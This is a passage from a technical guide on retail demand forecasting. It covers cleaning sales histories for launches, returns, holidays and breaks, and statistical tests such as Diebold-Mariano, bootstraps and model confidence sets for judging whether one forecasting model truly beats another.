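If a product launched in month 7 of an 18-month record and has sold 20 units a month since, including the six zeros before launch lowers its monthly average from 20 to 13.3.

For slow-selling products, the history should begin when the product went on sale, not when it first sold. Suppose a part has been on sale for 12 months and sold one unit, in month 10. Its average is 0.08 units a month, but a history that begins with the first sale gives 0.33.

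Partial months need a correction for time on sale. A product that launched on 21 June and sold 8 units by the end of the month averaged 0.8 a day, equivalent to 24 in a 30-day month. Airlines face a similar problem, and *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) recommends treating a cancelled flight as a period with nothing on offer, not a period without demand.

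Product withdrawals are harder to handle because the right treatment depends on when the planner knew about them. If the retailer had announced the withdrawal date by the forecast origin, the forecast should end on that date. Otherwise, the test should include the zero sales after the withdrawal.

Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend recording the dates of launches, withdrawals and replacements, because a program can't reliably work them out from product names. Planners can also use these records to lengthen a short history. If a 500-gram pack replaced a 450-gram pack, the planner may be able to join the two sales series, as long as customers treat the packs as the same product.

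### Missing records and returns

A zero in the sales history means the product was on sale but nobody bought it, while sales are unknown when a record is missing. *TimeHF 2.0* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system at the Chinese retailer JD.com that distinguishes between the two and treats zeros as valid observations.

Filling in missing sales can help a model that needs an unbroken series. But filled-in values are usually smoother than real sales, so scoring forecasts against them makes the forecasts look too accurate. Hobor and colleagues used SAITS to fill gaps in their retail data. In one product group, the filled-in values had a standard deviation of 0.53 units and a maximum of 23, compared with 5.42 and 353 for the recorded values.

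If a fifth of the test values were filled in like this, around the same average as the real ones, forecasting that average would have an RMSE of 4.85 instead of 5.42, a 10% improvement due only to invented data. The score would also favor whichever method most resembled the filling program. Hobor and colleagues avoided these problems by training on the filled-in values but scoring forecasts only against the original ones.

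The same applies to totals over the lead time. If one month of a three-month lead time is missing, the planner should leave that total out of the score.

Returns can make recorded sales negative. Suppose a shop sells 10 units on Monday, then sells 1 and takes back 4 on Thursday. Gross sales are 11 and net sales are 7, but replacing Thursday's −3 with zero gives a total of 10, which matches neither. Iyer and Dabbeeru set returns in the Favorita data to zero, which does little harm when returns are rare. A clothing retailer with many returns should keep them in a separate column. If returned goods go back on the shelf, net sales are the better guide to how much to order.

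### Moving holidays and promotions

Holidays that move between months can make a seasonal forecast wrong. Easter fell in April in 2025 and 2026, but in 2027 it falls on 28 March. A method fitted only to monthly totals from 2025 and 2026 will forecast the Easter sales for April instead of March. Because the business knows the date in advance, the planner should keep these periods in the history and add a column for the days before the holiday.

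Promotions can change which method ranks first. If method A misses by 10 units in normal weeks and 60 in promotion weeks, while method B misses by 14 and 30, then A ranks first in normal weeks and B ranks first in promotion weeks.

| Promotion weeks in a 12-week test | MAE of method A | MAE of method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 18.0 |

The planner should therefore score promotion weeks and other weeks separately, then weight the two scores by the number of promotions planned for the coming period. Iyer and Dabbeeru split their results this way. In all six Dominick's categories, the world model did worse relative to LightGBM in price-cut weeks than in other weeks. The other three retailers' data didn't show this pattern.

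Removing promotion weeks from the training data still leaves a distorted record of normal demand. Iyer and Dabbeeru cite earlier studies that measured dips in sales before and after promotions, when customers wait for the offer or use up what they have stored. Promotions also cause stockouts. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that deeper discounts made stockouts more likely, so recorded sales may understate the effect of a large price cut.

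### Breaks such as the 2020 pandemic

Suppose a shop normally sells 100 units of a product in April but sold 10 in April 2020 because it was closed for most of the month. A seasonal naive forecast, which repeats sales from the same month a year earlier, would be 90 too high for April 2020 and, if sales then recovered, 90 too low for April 2021. By 2021 the planner knew April 2020 had been unusual and could have used April 2019 instead. A backtest may make the same replacement at origins in 2021, but not at origins before the closure.

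No method could have forecast the closure from past sales, so errors in those months are little help in judging which method is better. But they show how large errors can become, so deleting them would make the business look safer than it is. The planner can report errors separately for the periods before, during and after the break. Origins shortly after the break are the most useful for comparing methods because they show how quickly each one adapts.

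A break in the training data also distorts forecasts of the range of likely sales. In one of Ebrahim and colleagues' processes, the level jumped by ten standard deviations of the noise 70% of the way through the history. The classical methods treated the jump as ordinary variation, so their 80% ranges were too wide and contained 97% to nearly 100% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's ranges were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89%. A planner who based safety stock on the classical ranges would have held far too much stock.

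A permanent break can turn a long history into a short one. If a rival opened next door eight months ago and sales have been a third lower since, ten years of records still help with the seasonal pattern, but only the last eight months show the new level. The planner has even less evidence about that level than about the level of the product with 18 months of sales.

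## When is one model's lead over another more than luck?

A lead that recurs in many separate periods is much stronger evidence that a model is better than a lead across thousands of products in the same few weeks. Most sales backtests contain too few separate periods to confirm a lead of a few percent. In that case, choosing the model that costs less to run or averaging the forecasts is better than trusting the ranking.

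### What counts as an independent observation

Suppose a retailer compares models A and B on 3,000 products over four successive 28-day windows. This gives 336,000 pairs of daily errors, but far fewer independent observations.

Results for different products are not independent, because the products share the same weeks. If only model A has a column for school holidays, it will gain on most products in a holiday week, but all those gains come from one event. The amount of independent evidence depends on how strongly the differences in error between A and B are correlated across products. If both models miss Christmas by the same amount, the miss cancels out of the comparison. With $n$ products and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two differences, the products provide as much evidence as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which is never more than $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.05, 3,000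 products are equivalent to about 20 independent ones.

Backtest windows aren't fully independent. Overlapping windows share test days, and even back-to-back windows share training data. In the M5 backtest by Iyer and Dabbeeru, each model trained on the latest 730 days before a 28-day window, so successive training sets had 702 days in common. A model that fit a misleading pattern in those days would probably repeat the error in the next window. Their four M5 windows all fall between November 2015 and February 2016, so they cover only one winter.

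Even if the windows are independent, a few of them provide little evidence that one model is better. A sign test counts how many windows each model wins. If the models are equally good, each has a one-in-two chance of winning any window, so the chance that one of them wins all $n$ is $2 \times (1/2)^n$, which is 0.125 for four windows and 0.031 for six. Four windows are therefore too few to reach the usual 5% level on this test, however large the lead. With ten, a model needs at least nine wins (p = 0.02).

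### The Diebold–Mariano test

The sign test ignores the size of each win. The Diebold–Mariano test, which two econometricians of those names proposed in 1995, uses the sizes and allows for overlapping forecasts. For each origin $t$, the planner calculates the difference in loss, such as B's absolute or squared error minus A's, and then divides the average difference by an estimate of its standard error:

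$$d_t = L(e_{B,t}) - L(e_{A,t}) \qquad\qquad \text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of origins and $h$ the horizon. $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is their covariance with the differences $k$ origins later. The sum stops at $h-1$ because of the overlap. With monthly origins and a three-month horizon, a surprise in March affects the errors of the forecasts made in December, January and February. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) explains that overlapping forecasts produce this correlation whichever models the planner uses.

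The planner with 36 months of sales has ten origins at a horizon of three months. Suppose B's absolute error minus A's is 4.5, 5.5, 4.5, 2.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 units. A has the smaller error at nine of the ten origins, and its error is 2.5 units smaller on average across all ten. The variance of these differences is 3.6, and their covariances at one and two origins apart are 2.6 and 0.6.

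If the planner ignored the covariances, the standard error would be $\sqrt{3.6/10} = 0.6$ and the statistic 4.2. Including them raises the standard error to $\sqrt{(3.6 + 5.2 + 1.2)/10} = 1$ and lowers the statistic to 2.5, which still exceeds 1.96, the 5% threshold for large samples.

Ten origins are not a large sample, though, and the original test finds differences too often in small ones. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, therefore proposed multiplying the statistic by

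$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and comparing the result with Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which has a higher threshold. For ten origins at horizon three, the factor is $\sqrt{5.6/10} = 0.75$. The statistic falls to 1.87 and the threshold rises to 2.26, so p is about 0.09. A lead that looked overwhelming is now only suggestive.

The table shows how large the uncorrected statistic must be to pass the corrected test at the 5% level. The last row has about as many forecasts as *Forecasting in the Fog*, an inflation study that describes even that sample as modest.

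| Origins | Horizon 1 | Horizon 3 | Horizon 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.38 | 3.02 | 5.06 |
| 22 | 2.13 | 2.35 | 2.77 |
| 206 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.03 |

At horizon one, the corrected test is the same as an ordinary paired t-test. In the eight-period example, the mean of all history beat the naive forecast by an average of 1.42 units over four origins, and the test gives p = 0.27 for that difference.

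### When the test breaks down

The test assumes that the differences have a stable average and variance, and that differences far apart in time are nearly unrelated. If model A was better before a competitor opened and model B has been better since, the average difference describes neither period, and the planner can't use a low p-value to choose between them.

The variance estimate can also come out negative, so that its square root can't be taken. This can happen if A's lead is large at every third origin and small at the other two, because the covariances are then negative and can outweigh the variance. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast evaluation tests and negative long-run variance estimates in small samples*, found that this happens often when the sample is small and the horizon is several periods long. One solution is to give the more distant covariances less weight,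 as in the Bartlett estimate, which can't be negative. Another is to use a step as long as the horizon, so that the forecasts don't overlap.

Differences in accuracy that change slowly over time cause the opposite problem. Coroneo and Iacone (2024) show in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* that the test loses power as the correlation over time rises, and that beyond a certain point it often reports differences that don't exist. Simple benchmarks are a common cause. When sales drift upward, a fixed average stays too low for months, so its errors run in long streaks. In their example of euro area inflation, the test couldn't distinguish a statistical model from a constant forecast of 2%, even at short horizons where the constant was less accurate. It may therefore be harder to show that a good model beats a poor benchmark than that it beats a strong rival. A planner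 can plot the differences in time order and treat the p-value as unreliable if they stay on one side of their average for long stretches.

Rare events are a third problem, and they affect safety stock. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) examines ranges that outcomes should fall outside only 1% of the time. Until the first such miss, the losses of two ranges differ only because of their widths, so the narrower one seems reliably better. In a simulation with 250 observations, the Diebold–Mariano test favored the narrower range in 12% of samples. When misses are this scarce, no valid test has much chance of finding the better range, and the extra differences that the Diebold–Mariano test detects are errors. A planner comparing forecasts of a 99% stock level should count the months in which demand exceeded that level before running any test.

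### Resampling products or resampling periods

Retailers with many products often use a bootstrap instead. They draw a new sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, recalculate the lead, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated leads forms an interval, whose meaning depends on what they resample.

Within each window, Iyer and Dabbeeru resampled the items with replacement 1,000 times, and an item drawn twice counted twice in every store and category total that included it. To compare models across windows, they resampled whole windows 5,000 times. They report that one model beats another across windows only if the interval for the difference between them excludes zero. Otherwise they report that they detected no difference, which doesn't mean that the models are equal.

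Resampling products shows whether the lead would hold for similar products in the same weeks, but not whether it would hold in other weeks. Suppose model A leads by 0.05 in scaled error across 1,000 products in December, and the lead varies between products with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the products are independent apart from the shared weeks, resampling them gives an interval of about 0.02 to 0.08. But if the lead across all products also varies between windows with a standard deviation of 0.06, the interval for A's long-run lead is about −0.07 to 0.17.

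Resampling windows is the right way to test whether a lead will hold in future periods, but a few windows are too few for a reliable answer. If A wins all four windows, every possible resample shows A ahead, so the interval always excludes zero. By the sign test, if two models were equally good, one or the other would still win all four windows 12.5% of the time, so the "95%" interval would wrongly exclude zero at least that often. Dependence between the windows makes the interval even less reliable. Iyer and Dabbeeru acknowledge that their procedure understates this dependence, and treat the item bootstrap as their main evidence.

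That evidence shows that the lead on M5 doesn't come from a few odd items, but it covers only one winter, so it can't show how the models compare in July.

### Model confidence sets

With ten models there are 45 pairs to compare, and separate tests will produce some false differences. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses the Diebold–Mariano test for two models and a model confidence set for several. The set doesn't need a benchmark. It works by elimination:

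1. Start with all the models and calculate the difference in loss for each pair, divided by its standard error.
2. Use a bootstrap to estimate how often equally good models would produce a largest difference at least this big.
3. If the answer is below 10%, remove the model that does worst against the others and return to step 1 with the rest.
4. Otherwise stop. The remaining models form the 90% set.

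With enough data, the set contains the best model at least about 90% of the time. It identifies a winner if only one model is in it. If there are eight, we can't rank them from the data.

Iyer and Dabbeeru calculated a set for each of 48 combinations of data set and level of aggregation. The average of LightGBM and their neural "world model" was in 39 of the sets, LightGBM alone in 27 and the world model alone in 25. Because there were only four to six windows, a model may have stayed in a set merely for lack of evidence against it, and the bootstrap over windows can also remove a good model by mistake. The counts favor the average, but the 48 results aren't independent, since a store's total is the sum of its items.

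### Rank tests across many series

Rank tests avoid the problem of products with different sales volumes. The Friedman test ranks the methods separately on each series, or on each group of series, and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would allow. If they do, the Nemenyi test gives the critical difference, which is the smallest gap in average rank that separates two methods:

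$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of methods and $N$ the number of series or groups. The factor $q$ grows with the number of methods.

Chin and colleagues ranked their 38 methods within 31 groups of spare parts with similar demand patterns, such as sudden changes in level. The Friedman test rejected the hypothesis that all the methods perform equally (p below $10^{-30}$). But at the 5% level, $q$ is about 3.86, so the critical difference was 10.9 ranks. The average ranks of the top 20 methods ran from 11.0 to 20.1, a spread of only 9.1, so no two of them differed significantly. Of the 38 methods, 28 lay within the critical difference of the best.

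A direct comparison of TimesFM with a weighted moving average was also inconclusive (p = 0.11). As Chin and colleagues note, this doesn't establish that the two are equally good. Halving the critical difference would take four times as many groups, and the existing 31 already come from one company and cover the same calendar months.

Very large collections have the reverse problem. With ten methods and the 30,490 M5 series for single products in single stores, the critical difference would be 0.08 ranks, so almost any gap in average rank would count as significant. The formula treats each series as independent, although all of them cover the same days. Ranks also don't reflect the size of errors, so a method that is slightly better than the others on 99 products and far worse on the hundredth still has an excellent average rank.

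### The best of many equal models

The more models a company tries, the more likely it is that one will look better by luck. Suppose the company's current method and every new model it tries each have a true MAE of 10 units. The backtest measures each MAE with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 units. The last column gives the chance that at least one new model appears significantly better than the current method when the company tests each one separately at the 5% level.

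| New models tried | Average MAE of the best | Average MAE of the runner-up | Chance of a false winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.72 | 10.28 | 5% |
| 5 | 9.42 | 9.75 | 9% |
| 20 | 9.07 | 9.30 | 21% |
| 100 | 8.75 | 8.93 | 40% |

With 20 models, the winner seems to reduce the error by 9%, and in one case out of five the planner will find the reduction statistically significant. None of this reduction will appear next year. As with the winner's bias on validation data, the effect is smaller when the models make similar errors.

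The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of models, which gives 0.25% for 20 models. A sign test needs at least ten windows to reach that level. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes a more direct test, which White introduced in 2000 and Hansen later modified. It tests whether the best model beats the benchmark, allowing for the number of models the planner tried. That number has to include abandoned variants. The planner can avoid these corrections by scoring only the chosen model on a held-out period.

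### Noise from random seeds

Neural networks start training from random values, so the same model trained twice on the same data gives different forecasts. Iyer and Dabbeeru measured this variation for their world model on six categories of Dominick's data, and found that the error score of a single fit had a standard deviation of 6.3% across random seeds. If the scores are normally distributed, two fits of the same model would differ by about 7% on average. A researcher who compares two models by training each one once could therefore mistake random variation for a real lead.

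Averaging the forecasts of five fits reduced the standard deviation to 1.8%. LightGBM varied much less between seeds.

The M5 results are more exposed to this noise because Iyer and Dabbeeru fit each model only once there to save computing. LightGBM led the world model by 0.012 in the M5 backtest, which is no larger than the noise from training. When they tuned the world model on earlier M5 windows, its starting settings gave scores that varied by 0.013 across three seeds.

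A fair comparison uses the same number of seeds for both models, chosen in advance, and reports the spread of the results. Keeping only each model's best seed favors the model with noisier training. Extra seeds don't replace extra test windows, because a hundred fits tested on one December show only how the model handles that December.

### What to do with a near tie

Detecting a small lead takes a lot of data. Suppose model A's true lead is 2% and the measured lead varies between independent windows with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the 5% level, the planner needs about 70 windows, or nearly six years of separate monthly tests. Detecting a true lead of 5% would take about a dozen windows.

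It helps to decide before the test how large a gain would justify the more expensive model. Suppose the minimum is a 3% reduction in error. If the interval for the gain runs from −1% to 2%, the cheaper model is the right choice, even though the test hasn't shown that the two are equally accurate. If it runs from −4% to 9%, the expensive model might still be worth it, and the planner can keep using the cheaper one while recording both models' forecasts for a few more months.

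A second model takes computing time and also needs staff who can maintain it and explain its forecasts to buyers. Iyer and Dabbeeru used 4,305 hours of computer time across nine data sets to search for good settings, and they describe the two tuned models as close in accuracy on items the models had trained on.

### When averaging helps

The other response to a near tie is to use both models and average their forecasts. If the forecasts are unbiased, with root mean squared errors of $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the average has a mean squared error of

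$$\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{4}$$

If the models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts lowers the RMSE by 13% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, but by only 2.5% when it is 0.9. Averaging can also raise the RMSE if one model is less accurate than the other. With a correlation of 0.9, the average is better than model A alone only if B's RMSE is no more than about 5% higher than A's. This limit rises to 30% with a correlation of 0.5.

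This helps explain why, in Zanotti's ensembling study, averaging the two most accurate models lowered the RMSSE on VN1 but not on M5. The M5 pair was XGBoost and LightGBM, and the formula gives a correlation of about 0.97 from their scores. This estimate is rough because the scores are averages over thousands of series, but it is plausible for two boosted-tree programs with the same inputs. The VN1 pair was two neural networks of different designs, and the 5% gain from averaging them implies a correlation of about 0.65. A planner should therefore average a model with one that makes different mistakes, even if the second model is slightly less accurate.

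The size of a lead also depends on the level of aggregation. For stores and larger totals on M5, Iyer and Dabbeeru's average of trees and a neural network had 7% less error than the better of the two models. For single items, it had only 0.3% less. Much of the error on a single item is random variation that no model can forecast, so both models share it and averaging can't remove it.

Across nine data sets and three ways of grouping the results, the average of the models' forecasts had the lowest error in 22 of 27 cases. In 240 comparisons with LightGBM using resampled items, the average was clearly more accurate in 106 and clearly less accurate in 18.

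They also stress that the average was never the least accurate of the three forecasts. This would be true of any two models, because the RMSE of an averaged forecast can't exceed the average of the two models' RMSEs, and the error measure they use is a weighted sum of scaled RMSEs. Averaging still protects a planner who doesn't know which model will fail.

In the final periods, the average of the two models' forecasts was the most accurate on three of eight data sets, compared with seven of the same eight in the backtest. Its mean error over the eight was still the lowest, at 0.652, against 0.662 for LightGBM and 0.686 for the world model. Its error was never more than 0.036 above that of the best forecast, while LightGBM's was as much as 0.078 above.

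Equal weights are a sensible default. Iyer and Dabbeeru also fitted weights on earlier windows for an ensemble of three models, the third being TimesFM with the planned prices and promotions. Weights fitted to the errors for single items in single stores did better than equal weights in 14 of 39 comparisons and worse in 7. Weights fitted to the errors at all levels of aggregation did better in 8 and worse in 16. The fitted weights partly reflect luck, as a model ranking does, because they are based on so few windows.

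For single items in single stores, averaging LightGBM's forecasts with those of TimesFM, a pretrained model, did at least as well as averaging them with the tuned world model's on four of the nine data sets. A retailer that already runs LightGBM can therefore try averaging its forecasts with a pretrained model's before building its own neural network.
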